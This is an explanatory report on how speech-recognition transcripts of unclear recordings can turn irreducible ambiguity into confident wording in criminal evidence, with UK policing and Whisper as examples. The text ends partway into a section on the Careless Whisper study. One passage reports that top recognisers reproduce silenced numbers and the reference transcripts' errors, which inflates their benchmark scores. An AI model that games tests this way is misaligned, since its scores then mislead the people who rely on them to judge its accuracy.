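# Reporting irreducible ambiguity in AI transcriptions used as legal evidence

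## Recordings, transcripts and speech recognition in criminal cases

In a criminal case, a transcript is a written version of recorded speech, such as a police interview, an emergency call or a conversation picked up by a hidden microphone. People have typed these transcripts for decades, but police forces and courts are now passing part of the work to automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that converts recorded speech into text. Some recordings do not contain enough information to settle what the speaker said. ASR software will usually still produce one fluent wording, which looks the same on the page as a wording that the audio fully supports.

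*U.S. v. Smith*, which a federal court in Michigan decided on 15 June 2026, depended in part on one mistranscribed word. The defendant asked Judge Terrence Berg to suppress statements he had made to two detectives the day after his arrest. Prosecutors had given the defence and the court an AI-generated transcript of the interview to help them follow the audio, and no court reporter had reviewed it. The transcript quoted Smith as saying "But I need to have an attorney here." Berg listened to the recording and wrote, in a footnote that eDiscovery Today quotes, that Smith had clearly asked a question: "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

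Under the right to counsel, police must stop an interrogation only once the suspect has clearly and unequivocally asked for a lawyer. *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) links this test to the Supreme Court's decision in *Davis v. United States*. The AI transcription reads like such a request, but what Smith said only raises the possibility of one, so Berg found that Smith had waived his rights and refused to suppress the interview.

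A reading is one candidate wording for a stretch of recorded speech. The mistake in *Smith* was a model error, which is a wrong reading of speech when the recording contains enough information to identify the right one. Berg found the audio clear, and a careful typist or a better recogniser could have got the sentence right. Irreducible ambiguity is doubt between readings that remains after the best available analysis because the recording lacks the information to decide between them. Suppose a door had slammed over the first syllable of Smith's sentence. "Do" and "but" might then both have fitted the remaining sound. Smith's intonation might still have favoured one of them, but if it did not, Berg could not have learned which word Smith used by replaying the file.

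Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York who studies transcripts in criminal justice, made much the same point to a House of Lords committee. Harrington wrote in *Written evidence (POL0002)* that when the only recording is bad, it is practically impossible to know what was really said.

Even good recordings contain passages that listeners cannot reliably transcribe. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, on the speech of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man talked for about five minutes in a quiet room, into a microphone worn at the neck. The three linguists still could not reliably transcribe 69 passages, roughly one a minute. The recogniser wrote words for 57 of them. For the other 12 it wrote nothing and did not mark the gap, a fault known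 as silent omission. The figure of 69 rests on the linguists' judgement and could be too high or too low. Further analysis might have resolved a few passages, but because the linguists worked by correcting the machine's text, they may also have accepted some wordings that the sound alone would not have supported.

### Types of recording

The most routine material is the police interview with a suspect. Police in England and Wales record these interviews digitally, and the typed version is called a record of taped interview (ROTI). The sound is usually fair, but people mumble and talk over one another. A solicitor, an interpreter and an appropriate adult (someone who supports a young or vulnerable suspect) may also be in the room with the suspect and the officers.

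In other recordings, the microphone was not positioned with transcription in mind. In emergency calls, the words that matter are often spoken in the background, away from the phone. A body-worn camera is on the officer, but the person whose speech matters may be across the street. Phones record video clips, voice messages and conversations, sometimes by accident, and doorbell and CCTV cameras record any speech they pick up. Covert recordings, which police or undercover officers make without the speakers' knowledge, are often the worst quality; Harrington gives the example of a device under a car seat. Courts also record their own hearings.

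Forensic phoneticians, who analyse speech sounds for legal cases, tend to reserve the term "forensic audio" for recordings that are hard to understand without help, but no rule sets how unclear a recording must be to qualify. According to Harrington, whether a recording reaches an expert depends on whether the officer or prosecutor knows that such experts exist, whether the audio seems bad enough, and money. If an officer writes down what he thinks he hears and nobody contests it, his version can go into evidence. A stretch of speech therefore becomes a "questioned utterance", one whose wording is disputed and matters to the case, only if someone thinks to challenge it.

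### Uses of a transcript

In *Smith*, the recording was the evidence, and the transcript was an aid to help people follow it. Helen Fraser, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, compared a reliable transcript of this kind to television subtitles when she appeared before the House of Lords Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025) inquiry. This arrangement protects listeners as long as they can hear the recording well enough to disagree with the transcript, as Berg did. With an indistinct covert recording, jurors may make out very little until they see the transcript, and they then depend on it for most of what they hear.

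In English and Welsh courts, the transcript of a suspect interview commonly replaces the recording. A prosecution barrister and a police officer read extracts aloud, one reading the questions and the other the answers. Kate Haworth, a forensic linguist and former barrister, told the Public Services Committee that she had looked for a good reason for this practice and found none. She suspects it dates from when cassettes were difficult to play in old courtrooms. The codes of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 do not require police to transcribe interviews. Serving officers explained the practice to the committee by saying that interviews can run for hours or days, the important evidence may be scattered through them, and court time is short.

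When a transcript is used without the recording, no one can check a wrong word against the audio, and the person reading aloud supplies the tone. Haworth found a group of typists who never used question marks because an officer had once told one of them to leave them out. Typists elsewhere in the same force put a question mark after everything an officer said. The meaning of a sentence like Smith's depends on this kind of punctuation.

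A transcript can also be the official record of a court hearing. Contractors produce these records for the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales. People consult them long afterwards to establish what a witness or judge said, and few readers will have the audio.

In practice, transcripts made for reference can come to be used as evidence. Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall of London's Metropolitan Police told a later session of the Public Services Committee that the police may over time have "blurred the lines" between a reference document and evidence for a court. He thought typed and machine-made transcripts were quite suitable for reference, but he preferred the footage as evidence because any transcript will have errors in it. This matters for doubtful passages, because a guess at the words is acceptable for finding a place in a recording but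 is poor evidence to put to a jury without the sound.

### Who makes transcripts, and how far machines have taken over

Civilian typists employed by the police produce most interview transcripts in England and Wales. Lord Blencathra, a member of the committee, put the national total at about 320 typists. In a 2025 freedom-of-information reply, the Metropolitan Police counted 139, though its records do not separate those who type from audio from those who copy documents. The force sends overflow work to an outside company, Appen. James Tompkinson, a linguist at York, told the committee that one force with 14 full-time transcribers produced 80 to 90 interview records a week, about 4,000 a year. Half an hour of interview can take a Metropolitan Police typist a day to transcribe. Expert work on indistinct audio is even slower, taking 60 to 100 times the length of the recording, and few people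 do it. Fraser said Australia uses dedicated transcription agencies for police interviews.

Police forces have taken up transcription software unevenly. Tompkinson knew of five forces that had started to use automated transcription by September 2025. Harrington and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and the replies showed that several were also exploring speech recognition for body-worn video and 999 calls. The University of York's *Policy brief explores safe use of speech recognition in policing* (2026) reported in March that some forces already used the technology. A letter from a government minister, Katz (2026), also gave no number, saying only that "some forces" were converting interviews and captured footage into text for case files. One reason for the uneven uptake is that chief officers have paid for most police AI out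 of their own budgets, according to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

The Metropolitan Police introduced automatic transcription on 24 April 2024, using Axon software, and has since been testing whether the software can draft statements from body-worn video and witness interviews. Officers may consult the machine transcript when they summarise an interview for prosecutors before charge, but those outside specialist crime units may not use it to produce the formal interview record. This rule keeps unreviewed machine text out of the trial, but a transcription error could still influence the decision to charge before any typist has listened to the interview. Kempshall's unit had been informally testing full machine transcripts. They arrived much faster than typed ones but contained more errors, and in one conversation the software had added a third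 speaker who was not there.

Greater Manchester Police considered AI transcription for interviews but declined to use it, citing its error rate and the region's accents. In February, Cleveland Police (2026) said in response to a request that it did not use AI to transcribe witness statements. By contrast, West Yorkshire Police in March became the first force in England and Wales to run AI analysis on its stored control-room calls, according to Police Professional's *West Yorkshire Police deploys AI in control rooms* (2026).

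Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) describes a new national centre, opened on 10 June with £75 million over three years, that will develop and test AI tools for all police forces in England and Wales. Its first large pilots, in up to ten forces during 2026–27, will use AI to sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence, with all forces to follow in 2027. According to Government Technology's *Government launches PoliceAI*, a further £16.5 million will pay for tools that include automatic transcription of 999 calls and of calls to 101, the non-emergency number. Speech recognition is thus moving from the interview room, where the sound is comparatively good, to recordings that are likely to contain more irreducible ambiguity.

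Probation officers use Justice Transcribe, a tool the Ministry of Justice developed in-house, to record and summarise meetings with the people they supervise. According to Scottish Legal News, the National Audit Office's October 2026 case study, *Productivity improvement*, estimated that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. The ministry's regular data on the tool cover the number of meetings summarised and the time saved, but Harrington and colleagues point out that the data include no measure of accuracy.

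The courts service is studying whether Justice Transcribe could produce Crown Court transcripts to the required standard at lower cost. Victims have had to pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a transcript, Carey reported in *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*. The contractors' current agreements come up for renewal in 2027. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the trial and asked for safeguards such as keeping the audio so people can check the text, according to Canadian Lawyer's *His Majesty’s Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service*. The Crown Court has also let six barristers record proceedings instead of taking notes by hand, Rose (2026) reported in September in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*.

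### Word error rate

When a supplier describes a speech recogniser as 95% accurate, the figure usually comes from the word error rate, or WER. To calculate it, a tester needs a reference transcript, a human-made transcript of the same recording against which to score the machine's output. The tester lines up the two texts word by word and counts the substitutions (S), the deletions, or omitted words (D), and the insertions, or added words (I). With N words in the reference transcript,

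WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Every error counts equally. Harrington and colleagues use a four-word reference, "I was at home", and three outputs with one error each to show why this is a problem.

| Machine output | Error | WER | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was at home | Substitution | 1/4 = 25% | The statement now concerns somebody else |
| I was home | Deletion | 1/4 = 25% | None to speak of |
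| I was not at home | Insertion | 1/4 = 25% | The speaker's alibi becomes its opposite |

The WER for the sentence in *Smith* is even lower, at 12.5%, because the software got one of its eight words wrong. In a 5,000-word interview, that error would add 0.02 percentage points to the overall WER. The missing question mark would normally not count, since testers usually remove punctuation before scoring.

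Harmless differences can raise the word error rate (WER) considerably. If a recogniser prints "going to" where the reference has "gonna", the difference in spelling is counted as an error. If it transcribes "summer's" as "some of us", that single mistake is counted as three errors, one substitution and two insertions. An average can also hide wide variation between speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) found a mean WER of 9.88% on the same thirteen recordings, with individual speakers ranging from about 3% to 32%.

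Irreducible ambiguity poses a more basic problem for WER, which requires a reference transcript containing the right words. Where the recording does not settle what was said, a tester can leave the passage out, as Harrington and colleagues did with their 69 unintelligible passages, but the recogniser's output there then goes unscored. The tester could instead count every word of that output as an insertion, but that would penalise a lucky guess and a wild one equally. If a human transcriber's guess is used as the reference, the score measures how far two guesses agree.

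## Why some recordings do not settle what was said

### Noise, distance and overlapping voices

The most common reason a recording leaves the words in doubt is that other sound covers the speech. *The Interaction of Target and Masker Speech in Competing Speech Perception* (2025) calls this effect energetic masking. Noise covers some parts of a word more than others. In *Speech Recognition in Natural Background Noise*, Meyer, Dentel and Meunier (2013) played short French words to 36 native speakers over headphones, mixed with the background sound of a quiet open field. They lowered the volume of the words to imitate a talker between 11 and 33 metres away. Listeners identified 77.8% of the words at 11 metres and 35.9% at 33 metres.

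Across all distances, the listeners got 91.5% of the vowels right but only 70.3% of the consonants. When they missed a vowel they usually typed nothing, but when they missed a consonant they more often typed a different one, such as "b" for "p". A listener can therefore hear most of a word, supply the wrong consonant and end up with another real word. Recognition of "m" and "n" at the ends of words fell sharply beyond 21 metres, and those sounds are the only difference between "gum" and "gun". The listeners heard each word alone, so they would probably have scored higher with whole sentences. *Gated auditory speech perception* (2014) notes that noise can also add features the speaker never produced, turning one consonant into another.

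Distance makes speech harder to understand mainly by weakening the voice relative to the noise. In the open, a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the noise around the microphone stays the same. Indoors, reflections from the walls also blur each speech sound into the next. Meyer and colleagues' figures don't include this effect because they chose a field with almost no echo.

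Speech is full of gaps, so when two people talk at once at about the same loudness, one or the other dominates each small patch of time and frequency. Most pieces of each voice survive, and the listener's main problem is assigning them to the right talker, according to *Formant-Frequency Variation and Informational Masking of Speech by Extraneous Formants*. Researchers call this informational masking.

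In *Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking*, Kidd, Mason and colleagues (2016) asked listeners to follow one talker against two or four others. The task was hardest when all the talkers were the same sex, spoke intelligibly and seemed to be in the same place. Changing any one of these made it easier. When the researchers removed the patches of sound in which the competing voices were louder, the differences between conditions disappeared, which suggests that listeners had been struggling to tell the voices apart. A single microphone makes this harder because it records every voice as if from one point.

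Phones, cameras and messaging apps make audio files smaller by permanently discarding detail that a listener is unlikely to miss. A traditional telephone line carries little sound above 3,400 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. The loss seldom matters in clear speech, but in faint speech under noise the missing detail may have distinguished one word from another.

### Casual speech, homophones and word boundaries

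In relaxed conversation, speakers also leave out information by shortening words and dropping whole syllables. *Effects of the semantic context* (2026) notes that casual speech has less energy between 1,000 and 3,150 hertz than careful speech. Noise in that range therefore masks it more easily.

*Native Listeners' Use of Information in Parsing Ambiguous Casual Speech* (Warner, Brenner and colleagues, 2022) examines pairs such as "he's" and "he was", which can both shrink to little more than a "z". The study used 184 utterances from phone conversations by 18 American students, recorded in a sound-protected booth with good headset microphones. Other students at the same university chose between the present and past tense for each utterance. When a beep replaced the crucial words, they chose correctly about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they heard the whole utterance, they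 were correct 87–88% of the time, excluding phrases such as "he was like", which were much harder. About one answer in eight was therefore still wrong, even with clean audio and a familiar dialect. In a conspiracy case, "he's in on it" and "he was in on it" could have different consequences.

Homophones, such as "sale" and "sail", sound the same however good the recording is, so listeners can tell them apart only from the surrounding words, which are usually enough. *Pupil Dilation Is Sensitive to Semantic Ambiguity and Acoustic Degradation* (2020) reports experiments in which homophones reduced comprehension only when the audio was also noisy or degraded. Listeners then had fewer clear words from which to work out the meaning.

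Speech also has no reliable equivalent of the spaces between printed words. *Arabic consonant length perception depends on the relative speech rate* (2024) describes earlier work showing that listeners may hear the same syllables as "downtown shipwreck" or "down township wreck" depending only on the speed of the syllables before them. In one murder case, the suspect said "showed a man ticket", but a transcript recorded it as "shot a man to kill".

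Small grammatical words are especially easy to lose where one word runs into the next. Neil Armstrong said afterwards that he had meant to say "one small step for a man", though many people hear "for man". *Revisiting Neil Armstrongs Moon-Landing Quote* (2016) compared his phrase with examples of "for" and "for a" from ordinary conversation, and found that the two forms overlap substantially. His phrase was slightly more typical of "for", but the sound fitted either reading.

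### Doubts that a list of words hides

A transcript can have every word right and still not show who said what. This can happen when one distant microphone records several people with similar accents. It matters because a threat is evidence only against the person who made it. In one English appeal, two phoneticians disagreed with police officers about which speaker was which. The court ruled the officers' identifications inadmissible and overturned the conviction.

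The difference between a question and a statement mattered in *Smith*. Sometimes only the pitch of the voice marks that difference, and noise can hide the pitch. Transcribers may therefore agree on every word but disagree about a question mark.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a sound was speech. Harrington reports that Richard Rhodes, a forensic audio practitioner, has come across police transcripts that included words for parts of a recording that contained no speech. Software can make the same mistake. In one test on a recording of a band rehearsal, speech recognisers transcribed the instruments as words and left out or garbled most of what people said.

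### The likelihood ratio

When two readings both fit the sound, a listener's choice depends partly on the recording and partly on what the listener expected to hear. Probability theory can separate the two. Let x be the recorded signal, and let A and B be two readings of it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of reading A after hearing the signal:

P(A|x) = P(x|A) × P(A) / P(x)

Here P(A) is the probability of A before hearing the signal, and P(x|A) is the probability of getting this signal if the speaker said A. The same rule holds for B. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(x), which leaves:

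P(A|x) / P(B|x) = P(x|A) / P(x|B) × P(A) / P(B)

The left side is the odds of A against B after hearing the recording. The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the signal is under A than under B. The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before anyone listened. *Likelihood ratio calculation for a disputed-utterance analysis with limited available data* (Morrison, Lindh and Curran, 2014) uses the same ratio to compare the prosecution's reading of a disputed word with the defence's.

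Suppose a covert recording contains a word that is either "gum" or "gun", and the signal is 1.2 times as probable if the speaker said "gum" as if they said "gun". Three listeners hear the recording with different expectations.

| Odds before listening | Odds after listening | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.2 to 1 for "gum" | "Gum", 55% |
| 9 to 1 for "gun" | 9 / 1.2 = 7.5 to 1 for "gun" | "Gun", 88% |
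| 99 to 1 for "gun" | 99 / 1.2 = 82.5 to 1 for "gun" | "Gun", 99% |

All three listeners heard the same recording, which slightly favoured "gum". The second was 90% sure of "gun" before pressing play and 88% sure afterwards, so the high figure came from expectation. A clear recording would have outweighed even the third listener's expectation. If the signal had been 1,000 times more probable if the word was "gum" than if it was "gun", that listener's odds of 99 to 1 for "gun" would have become about 10 to 1 for "gum", or 91%. The percentages assume that "gum" and "gun" are the only candidates. If the word could also have been "gone", both would be less probable, but the odds between them would stay the same.

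Some expectations about an unclear word are reasonable. If the speaker has just said "a stick of chewing", those words are part of the recording and are good evidence for "gum". If a transcriber expects "gun" because officers found a pistol in the speaker's flat, that expectation comes from outside the recording. The jury will hear about the pistol anyway, so if the transcriber relies on it to write "gun", the jury counts the same evidence twice.

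Harrington explains that listeners rely more on context as speech sounds become harder to make out. In one of Rhodes's cases, police thought two speakers were discussing quantities of drugs. An independent transcript showed they were talking about how much weight they could lift in the gym. Suggesting a wording to people can also change what they hear, an effect known as priming.

### Enhancement and further evidence

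Investigators often respond to a bad recording by having someone enhance it, for example by filtering out hum or boosting the frequencies of the voice. Enhancement can make speech easier to follow, but it cannot add information about the words that the recording lacks. Call the enhanced version y. The software produces y from x, without any separate access to what the speaker said. For a given x, it would therefore produce the same y, or the same range of possible versions, whether the word was "gum" or "gun":

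P(y|x, A) = P(y|x, B)

Someone who has both files therefore gets the same likelihood ratio as an ideal listener who has only the original. In the example, that ratio stays at 1.2.

Human listeners miss some of the information in a recording, so a filter may still help them notice what a loud hum had hidden. But Fraser, Aubanel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forensic Speech Enhancement* that enhancement tends to work best when the speech is already much louder than the noise, and such speech is often intelligible without it. Enhancement also works better against a steady background, such as the hum inside a moving car, than against music or other voices.

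Fraser and colleagues write that courts often assume they can judge an enhanced recording by whether it sounds clearer. But the listeners usually already have a transcript, and the enhancement may make a wrong transcript more believable. An earlier article, *Enhancing Forensic Audio* (2020), warned that enhancement can change what people hear in unpredictable ways without their noticing.

Newer enhancement software carries a further risk because it generates speech as well as filtering it. A generative system learns from many recordings what clean speech usually sounds like and uses this to rebuild damaged passages. Shi and Gao (2026) explain in *Grounded Decoding for Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Adaptive Code-Space Grounding* that these learned patterns can override ambiguous evidence in the recording and produce fluent speech with the wrong content. In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues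 (2025) describe the same fault under severe noise and present a system that substantially reduces it.

People may not notice when enhancement software gets a word wrong. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) reports a listening test in which listeners preferred some generative systems to the best conventional one. Listeners rated only overall sound quality and had no original for comparison, so a system could score well with the wrong words. A jury that heard "gun" in a rebuilt recording could not tell whether the "n" came from the speaker or the software.

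New evidence can reduce doubt where reprocessing the same file cannot. The original file may contain detail that a compressed copy has lost. A second microphone, perhaps in a bystander's phone, may have been nearer to the speaker, and two microphones in different positions can help separate overlapping voices. Video of the speaker's face would help distinguish "gum" from "gun", because the lips close for "m" but not for "n", though it would not help with words that look alike on the lips.

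Samples of the speaker's voice also help, because they show how that person usually pronounces each possible word. In a Swedish murder case that Morrison and colleagues describe, a witness in a police interview had said either "dom" (they) or the name "Tim". The same tape contained 29 undisputed examples of her saying "dom" and 16 of her saying "Tim". Jonas Lindh, a co-author of the paper, measured the timing of the first consonant and the resonances of the vowel in each. He concluded that the disputed sound was much more likely if she had said "dom" than if she had said "Tim".

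Ambiguity is irreducible only relative to the available evidence. A passage that nobody can resolve today may become clear next month if a recording from another phone turns up. Until then, it may be accurate to call its content "not retrievable". Fraser and colleagues say that experts should be able to tell a court this and recommend excluding the evidence.

### Disagreement between human transcribers

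An experiment with eight professional transcribers shows how much careful people can differ over difficult audio. The transcribers worked for Cambridge University Press on the pilot of a large collection of British conversation, and had training in the features of casual speech that are hard to write down. Each independently transcribed the same recording of just over four minutes, following the same conventions. A smartphone had recorded five adults talking over a meal in a busy restaurant in north-east England. The setting resembled that of many covert recordings, but the diners knew about the phone, and it was close enough to pick them up fairly well.

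The shortest transcript had 656 words and the longest 883. Two linguists later lined up the transcripts and found 170 separate turns at speaking.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns that all eight worded identically | 5 of 170 (3%) |
| Turns that more than half worded identically | 39 of 170 (23%) |
| Turns for which no two transcripts matched | 78 of 170 (46%) |
| Average overlap in words between two transcripts | 80% |
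| Agreement on who was speaking (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | 0.41 |

The longest turn on which all eight transcribers agreed was "yeah it is". Their agreement scored below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, so the transcripts were a poor guide to who had said what.

Some of the differences were trivial. Spelling differences counted as disagreements because the linguists required an exact match, and transcribers sometimes divided the same words into different turns. Other differences changed the meaning. One transcriber wrote "that's what I said" where others had "that's what I was thinking". One transcript had the question "can you see in this light?" where another had the statement "I can't see in this light". Four transcripts included "don't get too excited" and four did not. Some whole sentences appeared in only one transcript.

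Some of this probably reflects poor transcription rather than ambiguous sound. The transcribers came from the south of England and did not share the diners' accent, and nobody had told them that their work might serve as evidence. One wrote "ostensively", almost certainly a slip for "ostensibly". The missing sentences may reflect haste or honest doubt, since the linguists counted a turn marked as unclear as an omission. The linguists could not score the transcripts for accuracy because no correct version existed. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that this is a general problem with conversation, where transcribers lack the background knowledge that the speakers share.

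Transcribers agree far more closely when the material is easy. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a word error rate of only 2.57% between two independent human transcripts of 100 radio clips. Two transcripts of the restaurant audio typically differed in about 20% of their words, even ignoring word order. The measures and the transcribers were different, but a gap this wide suggests that the recording and the style of speech caused much of the disagreement.

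The experiment by Warner and colleagues also suggests that poor skill is not the whole explanation, because their listeners made errors despite knowing the dialect and hearing clean sound. However, those listeners heard only a short extract. The researchers took the correct answers from people who could replay the whole conversation and who agreed on every item used. Time and context can evidently settle many passages that a listener cannot make out on first hearing.

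To separate the two causes in the restaurant recording, the transcribers would have to listen again without seeing one another's versions. If a missing sentence then appeared in all eight transcripts, the earlier omissions were probably mistakes. One transcriber heard "what's in the chicken breast" where another heard "want some chicken breast in there", and the linguists thought that doubt of this kind might be impossible to resolve. If the transcribers still disagreed after repeated listening, ambiguity would be the better explanation. But agreement would not prove that the sound was clear, because eight transcribers who all expected "gun" at odds of 9 to 1 could all write "gun" even if the sound was slightly closer to "gum".

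## How a speech recogniser turns unclear sound into one text

Like the transcribers who expected "gun", a speech recogniser combines the recording with expectations about what people are likely to say. It learns those expectations from training data, and they can be strong enough to produce a complete sentence from very little sound. OpenAI's Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is a well-documented example. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Whisper's large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

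### From sound to probabilities

Whisper processes audio in 30-second chunks. The software first computes a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. It analyses the audio in 25-millisecond slices, starting a new slice every 10 milliseconds, and the original version measures 80 frequency bands in each slice. Each chunk therefore becomes a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows.

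A neural network called the encoder converts this grid into a series of numerical vectors, which represent the sound at each moment in the light of the sound around it. A second network, the decoder, uses them to write the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the decoder's calculation as:

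pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

Here yᵢ is the next token, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written, h is the encoder's output, and c is a prompt that specifies things like the language. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of "gun" therefore depends on the sentence so far as well as on the sound. Radford and colleagues also gave the decoder the text preceding the current chunk, hoping it would learn to use this wider context "to resolve ambiguous audio", so a wrong word in one chunk can influence the next.

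### What beam search discards

The software then turns these probabilities into a text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial sentences as candidates, extends each one and retains those with the highest scores. A candidate's score is the product of its token probabilities. Radford and colleagues kept five candidates for long recordings.

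Suppose the decoder has written "He put the" and an unclear word follows. With three candidates and invented figures, the search might end like this:

| Candidate | Probability of the unclear word | Probability of "away" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He put the gun away | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.322 |
| He put the gum away | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| He put the gown away | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |

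The software prints "He put the gun away" and discards the other two candidates, usually along with all the probabilities. "Gun" was only 1.34 times as probable as "gum", but the sentence would look the same if it had been 1,000 times as probable.

In Bayes' rule, 1.34 to 1 is the odds in favour of "gun" after taking the recording into account. If the sound alone favoured "gum" by 1.2 to 1, as in the earlier example, the wording alone must have favoured "gun" by 1.34 × 1.2, or about 1.6 to 1. The decoder does not calculate these two factors separately, so even a user who obtained its probabilities could not tell how much of the lead came from the recording.

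When Whisper transcribes a long recording, it retries a chunk if the average log-probability of the tokens falls below −1 (a typical token probability of about 0.37) or if the text is suspiciously repetitive. Retries add some randomness to the choice of tokens, and the reader sees only the final attempt.

Harrington and colleagues explain that older recognisers had separate models for sounds, pronunciations and word sequences. These recognisers commonly built a lattice, a network of competing words with their start and end times. Each link had one score for how well the word matched the sound and another for how well it fitted the word sequence. An analyst with the lattice could see, for example, that "gum" had matched the sound better but lost on the word sequence. Most users still received only the winning text, so the older design did not by itself show them where the wording was uncertain.

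Current software can often export its lower-ranked transcriptions too. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), for instance, uses a recogniser's five best candidates. Such a list records less than a lattice does, because all five sentences may contain "gun" and differ only in a trivial word.

### Why the output looks certain

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the next token of the supplied transcript. If 100 training clips have almost the same unclear sound, and 60 are transcribed as "gun" and 40 as "gum", the network scores best by giving the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so training can teach it to represent uncertainty. But it will learn to write "[inaudible]" only if the transcribers did so, and people who write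 captions for viewers probably seldom do.

Early versions of Whisper show how a network can learn to add details that are missing from the sound. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, so the models began to write speakers' names too. The names were plausible but almost always wrong, because half a minute of speech rarely reveals who is talking. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the models further on transcripts that did not name the speaker.

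Word error rate (WER) gives developers little reason to make a recogniser mark doubtful words. Writing "[inaudible]" in place of a word always counts as one error, whereas a guess with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.6 errors.

Public test sets can also reward guessing. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced spoken numbers in well-known test recordings. The top models printed the exact missing number in up to about 40% of cases. Some models also reproduced mistakes in the reference transcripts, such as leaving out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". On recordings from the European Parliament, the six models with the lowest WER reproduced 18–30% of the reference errors, while those with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. For many models, this behaviour weakened when a different voice read the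 same words. It inflates test scores but may therefore not carry over to police recordings.

A learned preference for familiar wording affects ordinary words as well. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) silenced one word or phrase in each of 8,927 passages from talks, meetings and audiobooks, then measured how far the probability of the correct wording fell in six recognisers. Depending on the recogniser, 33–49% of the single words it had transcribed correctly from the intact audio kept at least half their probability. When the recognisers transcribed the edited audio, they still produced the silenced wording 76–83% of the time in the fifth of passages where that wording depended least on its own sound.

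Sailor and colleagues caution that these words may not have come from linguistic context alone, because neighbouring sounds can carry traces of a word. The context also pointed to the right answer in these cases, but it is more likely to mislead when a speaker says something unusual. A low WER does not show that a system avoids this dependence on context, since the two had almost no correlation across systems and datasets.

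Many transcription systems also run a voice-activity detector, which passes only the stretches it classifies as speech to the recogniser. This reduces invented text, but any speech the detector misclassifies as noise is left out of the transcript, with nothing to mark the gap. Whisper's own procedure skips a chunk when its no-speech score exceeds 0.6 and its text has a low average probability. Faint speech in a covert recording could plausibly meet both conditions.

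In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses two filters before Whisper. On seven Russian lectures, its word error rate was 10.7%, against 16.8% for a rival system with one filter. They suggest highlighting doubtful words or declining to transcribe hard passages, but point out that software cannot mark a word as uncertain if it never wrote the word.

These filters and thresholds are set outside the model itself, so two products built on Whisper can behave differently. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running such models on servers, offers none of Whisper's usual thresholds. Knowing that a police force uses Whisper is therefore not enough to predict what its system will omit or invent.

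### Text from silence and noise

A hallucination is text in a transcript that corresponds to nothing said in the recording. Silence and noise tend to cause hallucinations because the decoder has little acoustic evidence and defaults to wording that was common in training. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 clips without speech. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips of room tone, 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the clips of other sounds. Typical hallucinations include "thank you for watching", a phrase from online videos.

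Zolkepli ran the model without its usual retries, and other tests give different rates. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the same model produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate depends on the choice of clips and the definition of a hallucination. If a lone full stop counts, large-v3 hallucinated on all 1,810 of Zolkepli's clips.

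Compilers of speech datasets usually cut the recordings down to the parts with speech, so a developer who tests only on this material will see few failures. Zolkepli searched two collections of online audio for obvious hallucinations and runaway repetition. The rate was 54.7% in AudioSet, which consists of uncut and often noisy clips, and 0.41% in GigaSpeech, whose clips contain mainly speech.

Hallucinating text during silence is a model error, because it is clear from the recording that nobody spoke. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that signals inside Whisper's decoder reliably distinguish speech from non-speech, even though the model writes confident text for both. The software could use these signals to output no text when there is no speech.

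### The "Careless Whisper" study

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside test of Whisper for hallucinations. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were a comparison group. The researchers divided the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's online service in April and May 2023.

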